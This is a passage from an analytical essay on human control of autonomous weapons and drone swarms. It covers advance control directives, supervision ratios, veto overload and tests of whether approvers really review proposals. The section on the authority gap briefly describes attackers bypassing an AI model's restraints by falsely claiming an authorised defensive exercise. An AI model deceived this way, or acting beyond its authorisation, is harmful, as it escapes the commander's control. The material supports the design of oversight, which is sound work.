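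In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat, where people must infer intent from confusing scenes. The Tornado was following the published procedures for returning to its base when it was shot down, so using these weapons in structured airspace may be riskier than he suggests. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan and once approved fire on the wrong location after his snipers, machine-gunners and the radio intercepts all seemed to agree. Two Rangers were wounded. He concludes that human judgment must stay, but his case also shows that approving each action does not prevent a mistake when all the available information supports the wrong decision.

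### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt (2023) proposes a more deliberate way to authorise systems that nobody will be able to reach. Her chapter shares the title *Meaningful Human Command* with the later paper by Hepworth and colleagues. She borrows from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to set out which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. A commander would similarly sign an advance control directive for a period in which people cannot intervene. The process runs roughly as follows:

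1. The staff collects what it knows about both sides' forces, the terrain and the likely weather. This becomes a baseline.
2. Engineers build a simulation of the operation that includes the autonomous system.
3. The commander, lawyers, engineers and other specialists run scenarios in it. They slow down fast systems, such as cyber defences, and speed up slow ones, such as underwater vehicles on long patrols, so that people can follow what happens.
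4. They settle which actions the system may take, what triggers each one and in what order.
5. They write the orders and run them in the simulation to see whether the system carries them out as intended.
6. The commander signs the directive. Senior commanders need to understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility.
7. In the field, the system compares its sensor readings with the baseline and acts only within the directive. It keeps a record, which it sends when contact resumes, and the staff uses this to improve the next directive.

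The document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it depends on, the missions it may carry out, the applicable law, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also divide responsibility between manufacturer and commander, and cover safety, record-keeping and the recovery of damaged machines. Devitt leaves the details to each country. Surprisingly, her list has no separate entry for expiry or revocation, although she defines a directive as covering a specified period.

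The medical comparison is most useful on consent. A patient's consent means little if the doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt applies the same test to commanders. If the staff shows a commander only the simulations that went well, the commander has not made a free decision and cannot properly bear responsibility for it. She also wants directives to cover inaction, such as whether an unmanned vessel should help the country's own citizens on a stranded boat even though this would reveal its position.

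### Extending a will or offloading it

Many campaigners would say that a system beyond recall is outside meaningful human control, however careful the directive. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, disagrees. He argues that such a system can still carry out its user's will, in four steps:

1. Machines have no will of their own. They run processes that people set in motion.
2. People control many tools without supervising them. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of the room, even while doing something else.
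3. Control over a tool does not require control over every result. A soldier who throws a grenade cannot predict where each fragment will land but still controls the weapon.
4. A user who understands a system's weaknesses can restrict where, when and against what it acts, until the likely results stay close to what the user wants.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farms, or not use it at all. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not always in the firing loop.

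He calls such a system "will-extending". He calls a system "will-offloading" when its user hands over the judgment itself, and his main example is decision-support software, because of automation bias. An officer who approves two hundred recommendations one by one may therefore have less control than one who spends a day setting limits for a drone and then loses contact with it.

But one mission can involve both. If planning software suggests the drone's limits and the officer accepts them without much thought, the officer has offloaded the judgment to the software and then extended it over six hours. Wood does not claim that all decision-support software works this way, and says that much depends on design and training.

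Wood's standard for control is also quite low. He holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. This keeps responsibility clear, but proving control then does little to show that a mission is acceptable. Wood agrees that the law and the circumstances may still rule a weapon out. He also excludes systems that keep learning in the field, since their behaviour may no longer match what the user approved.

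### When circumstances change

Suppose a navy sends an unarmed underwater vehicle on a thirty-day survey under one of Devitt's directives. On day ten, a storm moves a sandbank. The vehicle detects the difference from its baseline and turns back, as the directive requires. On day twelve, the two governments agree a ceasefire that closes the area to military vessels. The ceasefire changes nothing in the water that the vehicle could detect, so it carries on for another eighteen days.

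Better sensors would not fix this. The navy could require the vehicle to surface every 48 hours and return home unless someone renews its permission, which would cut the overrun from eighteen days to two at most. Surfacing uses battery power and may reveal the vehicle's position, but a commander who decides against it should at least recognise the risk of a longer overrun.

Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough of the possibilities. She hopes directives will work better for machines, since designers can limit a machine's functions and it won't change its mind. But a patient usually has a relative or doctor who can interpret the directive when something unexpected happens. The underwater vehicle has nobody to do this, so its inability to depart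 from the directive is a safeguard only while the directive still makes sense.

Wood's argument has a similar problem. In one version of his thermostat example, he can adjust the thermostat only in the morning, and it later makes the room too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition. Wood says he was in control all along and merely forgot about his colleague. That seems fair if the visit was in his diary, but if the colleague turns up unannounced, forgetting can't explain why the room is too cold.

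A patrol can last for hours, so circumstances have more time to change than during a bullet's flight of a second or two. This weakens a reply Wood could make, that nobody thinks a shooter loses control because circumstances can change while the bullet is in the air. He also says that precautions must grow with the distance in time and space, and that users can change their minds only until a point of no return. After that point, the system carries out what the commander wanted at launch, so the commander may be fully responsible for a result they strongly oppose.

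Devitt and Wood are therefore more convincing about who is responsible for a mission than about how to ensure it continues to make sense. Their arguments work best for short missions in places that change slowly. Permission for a longer mission should end when the facts that justified it no longer hold.

### The authority gap

Even with a working radio link, a system may finish an action before anyone can object. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, calls this an authority gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority the system exercises in those seconds. He gives three causes. First, people review actions more slowly than machines take them. Second, steps that look harmless, such as moving, scanning and opening a file, can add up to serious harm. Third, an adversary can bypass an AI model's restraints through conversation, as attackers did in a cyberattack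 disclosed in November 2025 by falsely telling a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise.

A commander can authorise a system's actions beforehand, so Oktenli goes too far in arguing that any action completed before a person can intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. But the argument fairly describes a mission in which the commander relied on a veto that nobody had time to use.

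He makes three proposals:

- Put the permission check outside the AI model, preferably in hardware the model does not control. A forged message might convince the model that its area has changed, but the separate check would still block it at the old boundary. The check needs its own reliable clock and position, however, or an enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could fool both.
- Make the system pause before a high-stakes action, and abort if permission does not arrive in time. This suits a strike on a building. It suits missile defence badly, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot showed.
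- Let the stakes determine how much the system may do alone. It could collect more data or change position by itself, but a strike near protected civilian buildings would need a person's explicit approval. The result is always one of four: act, hand over to a person, hold or abort. This depends on correct information about the target, and the school at Minab would have been in the wrong category.

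None of these clearly solves the problem of harmless steps adding up, because a check on each action judges that action alone. The commander could add cumulative limits, such as no more than three low passes over the same house in an hour. Oktenli's essay contains no test results, so it is unclear how well his external check would work in the field. Keeping the Patriot launchers on standby was a crude version of that check, and it failed because an officer took them off standby without meaning to give permission to fire.

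### Twelve aircraft over a river crossing

Suppose a brigade wants to send a relief convoy over a river and needs to know who else is using the crossing. It has twelve unarmed unmanned aircraft, which can watch for six hours. An officer has checked the crossing and found no civilians, but people move about, so the check is good for only two hours. The commander signs this:

- Purpose: find out whether military vehicles are using the crossing, so that the brigade can decide at 13:00 whether to send the convoy.
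- Area: within three kilometres of the crossing, plus one marked route home.
- Duration: 06:00 to 12:00, with every aircraft out of the area by 12:00.
- Permitted actions: watch and record from above 500 metres. While the civilian-presence check is current, the aircraft may also descend to 150 metres and label vehicles as military in their reports.
- Forbidden: flying over the clinic on the east bank, or sending locations directly to any weapon.
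- Conditions for stopping: end low flights and labelling if more than ten people appear on foot. Go home if fewer than eight aircraft are working or position data becomes unreliable.
- Lost communications: stay above 500 metres, stop labelling, wait ten minutes, then take the marked route home.
- Revocation: the commander, the duty officer or the operator can stop the mission. Only the commander or a superior can restart or widen it.

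The low flights and the labels both depend on the check. A drone at 150 metres could cause panic on a narrow crossing, and other headquarters will see the word "military" on a label without knowing how old the check is.

If nobody renews the check by 08:00, the aircraft climb, stop labelling and keep watching. If the authorisation had a single expiry time of 12:00, the aircraft would rely on the dawn check for four hours after it lapsed.

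The two hours should run from the observation, not from the signature. If each image is already 30 minutes old when the officer signs, each check covers only 90 minutes, and covering six hours takes four checks instead of three. The officer can use the aircraft's own video, but should also ask someone independent, such as the ferry operator.

Suppose the officer renews the check at 08:00 from a live image, and the renewal expires at 10:00. At 09:10 two hundred people arrive with carts, so the check is out of date fifty minutes before it expires. The aircraft should detect the crowd and end the low flights, with or without a radio link. If trees hide the people from the software and the staff miss them too, the expiry at least limits the mistake to fifty minutes.

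| Change | Fresh approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft fails | No | Eleven are left, and the minimum is eight |
| The operator sends everyone home early | No | Stopping never needs permission |
| A new check finds no civilians | No | The commander has already provided for renewal |
| The staff wants low flights despite the crowd | Yes | The fact behind the permission is no longer true |
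| The brigade wants to watch until 14:00 | Yes | The commander approved six hours |
| Replacement aircraft have different software | Yes | The commander approved different behaviour |
| A ceasefire begins | Yes, after an immediate stop | The rules of engagement may have changed |
| Another unit wants the video to choose targets | Yes, probably from a higher commander | The purpose is new and the possible harm much greater |

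The request for the video is the easiest to miss because the aircraft would fly as before, within every limit on board, and no alarm would sound. Somebody on the staff has to remember that the commander approved a search for a safe route, and refuse to share the video until an officer with the authority to approve strikes has considered the new use.

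## Supervising many units at machine speed

One operator can probably supervise the twelve aircraft over the river crossing, because they mostly circle and film. If the brigade sent forty aircraft that often needed decisions, the same operator would fall behind within minutes, even if every aircraft worked perfectly, because each would get less of the operator's attention. A group can also fail in ways that a single unit can't, and an operator who checks the units one at a time may miss those failures.

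### How many units one person can supervise

For fan-out, the number of units one person can properly supervise, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives a formula that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a unit can run alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person must then attend to it before it can run alone again. Fan-out is the number of such units one person can supervise. If each unit can run alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, fan-out is (10 + 1) / 1, or eleven. The operator gives each unit a minute in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

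This schedule leaves the operator no spare time, and it works only if the units call in strict rotation. If all eleven lose satellite navigation and call at once, the last one waits ten minutes. A headquarters should therefore assign fewer than eleven units to each operator.

Measured times give similar numbers. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a mixed-reality display for supervising fleets of inspection drones, people needed about 5 seconds to relaunch a recharged drone, 38 seconds to steer one by hand after a warning, and 51 seconds to replan its route. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, half the time only to be relaunched. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve drones per person.

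An operator with a low average workload can still be busy when a unit needs help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten laboratory robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but cautions that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". At 31%, if calls for help come at random, nearly three in ten will find the operator already busy. Waiting may not matter for a robot arm that can pause, but it can for an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

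The basic formula also leaves out the time a unit waits before anyone attends to it. The operator may be busy with another unit, may need a moment to remember what this one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added these waits to a simulation of unmanned aircraft, and the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67%. The main cause was that operators didn't notice when an aircraft needed help. The number still fell by 36% when the aircraft were highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions. A 67% cut would reduce eleven units to about four, and a 36% cut would reduce them to about seven.

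### What a veto is worth at forty units

If forty units each ask for a decision every five minutes, their supervisor receives a request every 7.5 seconds on average. A supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand each request and three to stop the action, as in the earlier veto example, can consider only 23 of the 40 requests in five minutes, even without a break.

| Units | Time between requests | Considered in five minutes | Not considered |
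|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 seconds | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 seconds | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 7.5 seconds | 23 | 17 |
| 100 | 3 seconds | 23 | 77 |

If each action needs approval, unanswered requests pile up. After an hour about 200 are waiting, and a new one will wait about 44 minutes. If the units act unless someone vetoes the action, there is no queue, but about 200 actions an hour go ahead that no one has considered. The supervisor could divide the time equally among all the requests, but each would get 7.5 seconds, which is less than it takes to understand one.

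Suppose one request in a hundred is a serious mistake, which makes about five an hour, and the supervisor recognises 80% of the mistakes among the requests they consider. They will stop about 46% of all the mistakes. The rest will get through, even though the commander can truthfully report that a person has the power to veto every action.

Longer warnings don't reduce the number of requests a supervisor has to review. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that Patriot crews in 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, though the British inquiry gave about a minute for the Tornado. With forty units, a minute's warning gives the supervisor more time for any one request, but eight new requests arrive in that minute. The headquarters has to reduce the number of requests, add people, or accept that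 the veto covers only some of the actions.

### Experiments from Tomahawks to OFFSET

Most estimates from before 2010 said one person could supervise four to twelve vehicles, and much of the difference came from how much work the software did. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide that work into keeping an aircraft stable, steering it along a route and running the mission. Someone who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the mission. In one study, operators could handle up to twelve Tomahawk missiles because the missiles did everything except make the mission decisions. In another, the limit was five armed drones attacking air defences.

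In early tests of a robot search task, performance levelled off at about eight robots. However, *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found tasks with no such plateau, so no single number applies to all missions.

More automation did not always help. With up to four aircraft, people performed better when the software waited for their approval than when it gave them a set time to object before it acted. But in an experiment with four, six and eight armed drones, operators got used to approving proposals that were usually correct, and they attacked more objects that were not targets under the higher levels of automation.

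The largest field test took place in November 2021, at the end of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At an army training site built like a town, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed small ground vehicles and drones that searched buildings and dealt with mock enemies. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!"

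The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Across twelve shifts and two commanders, 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3%, were in the overload range. On the busiest day, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, up to 30 of them virtual, over a two-hour shift. During the first 35 minutes, while distinguished visitors were watching, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range.

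The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came on another day, when the shared network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with only 30 virtual vehicles. Faults seem to have added more to the commander's workload than the number of vehicles did. Fan-out estimated from a day without faults will probably be too high.

There are several reasons not to take OFFSET as proof that one person can control a hundred armed vehicles:

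- Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders were working and whether they could run the missions, not how good each decision was.
- Both commanders had belonged to the project team since 2017. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and helped decide what to do next.
- The vehicles identified enemies and civilians by reading printed tags, which is much easier than telling a farmer from a fighter.
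- The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload from a model of a different task. This is a large gap for a job that consists mostly of looking.

The result still shows that people can direct far more vehicles when they assign tasks to groups than when they steer each one.

The number of units can also change during a mission, as some fail and others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload. Adding or removing two drones barely affected accuracy, but after a small decrease people often felt as busy as before. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight or more. The participants were members of the public watching dots, and software would normally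 report a missing drone. Even so, it seems sensible to give an operator extra units a few at a time, and not to assume that removing two will immediately reduce the operator's workload.

### Aircrew and combat drones in 2025 and 2026

Recent trials with combat aircraft have involved far fewer units than OFFSET. In June 2025, a crew member aboard an Australian E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft, controlled two MQ-28 Ghost Bat drones on a mission against an airborne target, as Dougherty (2025) reports in *Milestone for Ghost Bat with new airborne test of 2 aircraft*. The same person controlled a third, simulated drone, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Boeing, RAAF demonstrate airborne control of multiple MQ-28 drones*.

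Army Recognition's *Simulated trials mark initial step toward drone helicopter interoperability for French Army* describes a French military test that linked helicopter and drone simulators for a reconnaissance mission with one NH90 helicopter and two drones. Test pilots and personnel from two helicopter regiments took part. According to DefenseMirror's *French DGA Simulates First-ever Drone-Helicopter Teaming*, crews repeated each phase with the work divided in different ways while testers measured cognitive load. Measuring cognitive load is a better way to set supervision limits than checking whether a crew finished the mission, because it shows which division of work leaves someone with attention to spare.

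American pilots have practised controlling combat drones with tablets. In a Navy simulator, F-35 pilots controlled several by touch screen (Naval Aviation News, 2026). In a live flight hosted by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2026), one aircraft commanded two stand-in combat drones, which patrolled, engaged virtual threats and flew home by themselves. The first F-22 pilot to control a combat drone in flight did so in early October 2026, with a single YFQ-44A (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

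Two or three drones is far fewer than OFFSET's hundred, but a fighter pilot also has to fly the fighter, and a combat drone moves faster and can do more damage than a small quadcopter. Someone who only has to watch the drones can supervise more. In wildfire simulations, pilots could supervise four aircraft even in complex situations, according to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*.

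The US Air Force has not said how many drones it expects one pilot to control. It wants at least 500 drones by 2032, and suggested ratios range from three to eight per fighter, according to Trevithick (2026), *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, Major General Joseph Kunkel said in January 2025 that testing and simulation pointed to a higher number than the service had expected, even with less sophisticated autonomy. The number is classified.

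Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, sounded less confident on 1 December 2026, when he said that cognitive load was "literally overwhelming" operators' ability to do everything the service needs, and that connecting everything risked "drowning people in the data". Both generals may be right, because a drone that flies itself needs less steering but adds sensors whose data somebody has to understand.

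Pilots can adapt to some of this. According to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*, they first demanded as much information and detailed control as possible, then asked for less data as they gained confidence. Having less data reduces workload, but a pilot who has switched off most of it is less likely to notice when a trusted drone starts to behave oddly.

### Failures that appear only in groups

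Units that share an input can all make the same error. Suppose each of forty drones has a 1% chance of misplacing a clinic on its map. If their maps are independent, usually at most one drone is wrong, and it stands out from the others. If all forty use the same map, there is a 1% chance that every drone is wrong, and a supervisor who looks for a drone that disagrees with the rest won't find the error.

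OFFSET had two failures of this kind. Vehicle positions reached the commanders through a shared network, and at one point the display was at least half a minute out of date for the whole swarm. One commander described the team as "flying blind". On a windy day, several drones of the same older model began to fall out of the sky soon after launch, probably because the wind tilted them further than their settings allowed. The display was not updating at the time, so the commander could not start calling them back until about six minutes after launch.

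Shared software creates a similar weakness. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind software enabled US combat drones to fly in formation and carry out long-range air-combat tactics. Sharing software makes a formation much easier to coordinate, but a bug could affect every aircraft at once.

Units can also cause problems by reacting to one another. When an OFFSET commander launched many vehicles at once, each planned its own route, and large numbers got in each other's way. They often resolved this themselves, but sometimes the commander had to move them apart. The virtual vehicles could not block one another, so adding them to a swarm made congestion look milder than it would have been with real vehicles.

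In a fight, the units might react to one another's reports. For example, one drone might mistake a tractor for a missile launcher, and two others might turn to look. If the software counts their turning as confirmation, the supervisor sees what appear to be three detections, although all the evidence comes from one drone's mistake. The software should show how many separate observations support a report, not how many units repeat it.

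Approvals that are reasonable individually can together produce a result that nobody approved. Suppose a town has four bridges, and four officers, each responsible for one sector, each approve closing a different bridge for the night. Each officer acts within their authority and reasonably assumes that ambulances can use the other three bridges, but together the closures cut the town off from its hospital. Someone above them needs to track how many bridges are closed and have the authority to refuse the fourth request.

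Machine speed is most dangerous when two opposing forces both rely on it. Suppose two navies patrol a strait with unmanned boats, and each has programmed its boats to answer a hostile act within two seconds by going one step further. A boat from one side follows a boat from the other. The second boat blocks it, the first switches on its targeting radar, the second jams the radar, the first fires warning shots, and the second fires to hit. This takes ten seconds, as long as the supervisor in the earlier example needs to understand a single request. Neither commander decided to start a battle, but both had approved a rule that may have looked like restrained self-defence.

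Public evidence about such clashes is thin, and no published trial seems to have measured how two automated forces escalate against each other. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, discuss a related problem with very fast weapons. They call automation "brittle" if it fails suddenly and without warning, and fear that such failures could cascade when there is almost no time to respond. The language models in Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises never made a concession when losing. Those models are very different from the software in a patrol boat, but the result is a reason to write backing down into the rules rather than expect it to happen by itself.

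### Designs that save attention

A supervisor can give one task to a group of units, such as ordering eight drones to search a building, and let the software decide which drone takes which wall. If forty units each need a decision every five minutes, the supervisor gets a request every 7.5 seconds. If those units work in five groups, and each group needs a decision every five minutes, a request arrives once a minute. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that spreading one command over many robots also reduces the interaction time for each robot. Nobody could have directed the OFFSET swarm without some grouping.

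But one wrong order now sends eight drones to the wrong building. The supervisor also depends on the software to choose the right units. During OFFSET, the software would assign real and virtual vehicles to the same task, and a mistake could have launched real drones near the safety crew. One commander had to pick out the virtual drones by hand and felt "red lined" when this kind of work continued. Grouping saves attention only while the supervisor can trust the allocation, so the software should let the supervisor exclude units before assigning them.

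With **alerts by exception**, units send a message only when something is unusual. This suits long patrols where little happens. But silence is as ambiguous as it is with a veto, and may mean only that the software has not recognised a problem. The alerts may also all arrive at once, as with the eleven units that lose satellite navigation.

Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software adds engine power to stay on schedule, so the boat appears fine until the engine reaches full power. They want the software to alert the supervisor that it is compensating, and how fast the situation is changing, before the engine reaches that limit. These warnings add alerts to a design meant to reduce them, but an early warning is easier to deal with than a boat that suddenly stops in a shipping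 lane.

Michael Santoro, in the Modern War Institute essay that criticises late overrides, proposes that operators monitor how the whole system performs instead of intervening in individual decisions. He gives the example of an operator who sees a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. The operator usually has no more information than the software and far less time to process it. Santoro thinks doctrine and law should settle beforehand how to balance the risk of missing a threat against that of attacking an innocent driver. During the mission, operators would look for patterns that depart from what the designers expected, and step in when the system seems to be failing.

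A supervisor who can't keep up with forty units might well notice that the software is flagging twice as many vehicles as it did yesterday, but this drift becomes visible only after a number of decisions. Suppose the software normally marks five in every hundred vehicles as hostile, and a fault raises this to ten. At 480 decisions an hour, a hundred decisions take about twelve and a half minutes. Even then, the increase might be due to chance or to more enemy vehicles in the area. If the units attack the vehicles the software marks, they may already have hit five by mistake.

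A single error, such as one school on a list of a thousand targets, produces no drift. Santoro also underrates operators who have extra information, such as a phone call from someone in the village. Drift monitoring is a good second job for a supervisor, though it is better to give it to a second person. It can't replace a decision about each strike when one mistake may kill a family. If there are too many strikes to decide on each one, the force should slow down.

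**Splitting supervision.** If four people supervise ten units each, each person gets one request every thirty seconds. At 13 seconds per request, that leaves them more than half their time free. On the last OFFSET shift, the two commanders split their part of the town into east and west. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder because he had to tell his colleague what he was doing and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary. Neither could see a task the other was preparing until it went out to the vehicles.

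These two men shared a room and trusted each other. A dispersed team has to maintain that trust over a radio or a shared screen. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), pairs of people shared eight robots. The paper lists weak engagement, poor awareness of the task and lack of trust in other operators among the causes of the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people supervising automation perform badly. Another problem, as with the bridges, is that four attentive supervisors may still miss a harm that appears only when someone adds up their decisions.

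Supervisors at different levels may also want different things from the same units. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* argues that a pilot can react faster to a changing fight, while a command centre sees more of the campaign. In its example, F-35s and drones are hunting enemy fighters when other enemy fighters threaten an important aircraft hundreds of miles away. The command centre can send the drones to protect that aircraft, but that would leave the F-35 pilots at greater risk than they planned for. The orders should specify beforehand who can take the drones and how the pilots will be told.

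Forced pauses stop the software at set points until a person has looked at the situation, or at least until a fixed time has passed. Stock exchanges use similar pauses. During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated selling helped drive prices down within minutes, an exchange's system halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The contract's price steadied when trading resumed.

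Unlike a trading halt, which stops every trader on an exchange, a commander's pause doesn't stop the enemy. An enemy who learns what triggers the pause may also trigger it on purpose. Like the pause that Oktenli proposed, this one suits only actions that can wait. Units also need something safe to do during the pause, such as circling or moving away, because a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air.

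A pause can help even if only one side adopts it. Suppose one of the two navies forbids its boats to go beyond blocking without an order from a person, except to defend themselves against actual fire. Its boat follows, the other boat blocks it, and the exchange stops there because the other side's software has no further step to react to. If the other boat was going to attack anyway, the pause gives it a few seconds' advantage. The commander has to weigh that against the risk of starting a battle over a boat that was only blocking.

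## Testing and recording whether human control is real

A navy can order its boats to wait for a person's approval before they go beyond blocking, then assign an officer who approves every request. On paper, this looks the same as having an officer who considers each one. To tell the difference, an inspector has to find out whether the officer would refuse a bad request and whether the boats would obey the refusal.

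Approval is only a formality if the approver would have said yes whatever the plan contained. To have real control, the approver needs the relevant facts, time to consider them, the authority to refuse, and a way to make the refusal take effect. An inspector can measure most of these conditions, but each measure can look good even when control is poor.

### Five measures and what they hide

The easiest number to collect is the time an approver spends on each proposal. Very short times show inadequate review, because nobody can check the evidence for a target in five seconds. Long times are only weak evidence of careful review, since the approver may have been doing something else. An average is even less useful because it can hide very short reviews. If an officer approves 400 proposals in 20 seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of another 100, the average is two minutes and 16 seconds,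 which is far from the time spent on any of the 500 decisions. The inspector should ask for the full range of times and how often each occurred, as well as the times during the busiest hour.

The share of proposals that people change or refuse falls when they stop checking, but it also falls when the software improves. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* and want units to record each rejection with its reason. An officer who properly checks 500 good plans and approves them all has still made 500 decisions, so the paper is wrong to conclude that the software has in effect taken over the decision once people approve almost everything. Staff who know that an inspector wants to see changes can also inflate this share by moving start times by a minute. Changes should therefore count only if they significantly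 affect the target, the force, the timing or the risk to civilians.

A planted-error test comes closest to measuring human control directly. The inspector puts proposals with known faults into the review queue and counts how many the unit stops. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The result will overstate how well the unit catches faults if the planted ones are too obvious or if someone warns the reviewers, and the test covers only the kinds of fault the inspector thought of.

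Stopping time should be measured from the stop order until the last unit is safe. If 38 of 40 drones turn back after 25 seconds and two that are out of contact carry on for six minutes, the average is 42 seconds, but those two could do a lot of damage in six minutes. A drill with perfect radio links will also underestimate the stopping time. This measure doesn't include the time it takes someone to realise that the mission needs stopping, which may be much longer.

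Finally, the inspector can ask approvers, away from the screen, what the plan was for, which option they turned down, and what fact would have changed their mind. A fluent officer can pass by repeating the software's summary, and a good officer may explain her reasons badly. Comparing the answers with the system's logs helps, because it can reveal that an officer cited a photograph she never opened.

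### A unit that approves 490 of 500 proposals

An approval rate alone does not show whether a unit reviews proposals well. Suppose a unit approves 490 of 500 proposals, or 98%. A critic could take this as evidence of rubber-stamping, and the unit's commander could take it as evidence that the software is good and the staff are right to trust it. If exactly ten proposals were faulty and the unit refused those ten, its review made no errors. If a hundred were faulty and the unit refused ten of them, it approved the other ninety. It may also have refused ten sound proposals and approved every faulty one.

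The inspector now adds twenty faulty proposals to the following week's queue. The unit catches eleven and approves nine, a catch rate of 55%. If it catches real errors at the same rate, and all ten of its earlier refusals were justified, the original 500 contained about 18 faulty proposals (10 ÷ 0.55). About eight of those are among the 490 it approved. Other units with the same 98% approval rate could have done much better or worse:

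| Planted errors caught | Estimated faulty proposals in the 500 | Estimated number approved anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 10 or 11 | Fewer than one |
| 11 of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| 2 of 20 | 100 | 90 |

With a sample of only twenty, the unit's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%, which would put the number of faulty approvals between about four and nineteen. The ten refusals also need checking, because if only five were justified, the estimate of eight faulty approvals drops to about four.

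The inspector can learn more by planting several kinds of error. For example, five proposals might rest on old photographs, five break a prohibition, five leave out nearby civilians, and five have a summary that doesn't match the orders the units would receive. If the staff catch all five with old photographs, four that break a prohibition, two that leave out civilians and none with a mismatched summary, their main problem is that nobody reads the orders. The staff should put the orders beside the summary and make a named person compare them, which would work better than telling everyone to be more careful.

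A unit that refused every proposal would catch all twenty errors, so the inspector also has to count how many sound proposals it turns down. The commander should set a pass mark before the test, because almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. There is no agreed standard for the pass mark. Catching eleven of the twenty errors would be hard to defend for strikes near housing, and a sensible response would be to cut the number of proposals per shift and test again.

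Nine of the faulty proposals got through, so a test that plants strike proposals must keep them from reaching a weapon. Someone outside the unit needs a list of every planted proposal, and the system has to block them after approval. A force that can't guarantee this should run the test in an exercise and accept that people may be more alert there than in real operations.

### The National Defense University account

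A unit that passes today may fail in a year without anyone deciding to give up control. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay for the US National Defense University, describe how this happens. The views are their own and not the university's. They distinguish five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Main danger | What the person or institution should do |
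|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the data | Interpret and verify the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks and shapes the options | Decides, with help | Choices narrow before anyone deliberates | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watches and can step in | Watching becomes passive | Intervene at fixed points and hold compulsory reviews |
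| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within set missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spreads too widely | Build in ethical limits and clear accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself | Oversees strategy, away from the action | Escalation, and nobody clearly to answer for it | Validate before use and set limits in doctrine |

People question the software less as it proves fast and consistent, and they may eventually give its reasoning as much weight as their own. Authority also moves to designers and to the officers who authorise the system beforehand, so it becomes harder to tell who decided what.

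In the last and most worrying step Annett and Giordano describe, commanders begin to judge results through the same data systems that produced the plan. For example, software might recommend a strike on a command post, detect that the post's radios have gone quiet, and report success. If the enemy staff had moved next door and switched to telephones, the next plan would start from the software's false report. Only a source outside the system would reveal the mistake. Annett and Giordano admit that checks against outside sources use up some of the time the software saves, which is why a busy headquarters will be tempted to skip them.

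Their remedy is the Synthesized Command and Control model, which they have also proposed as a way to set limits before the software starts. For oversight, Annett and Giordano would have a force do roughly the following:

1. Adjust the level of autonomy to the mission, with deeper human involvement where the risk is high and more automation, with safeguards, where time is short.
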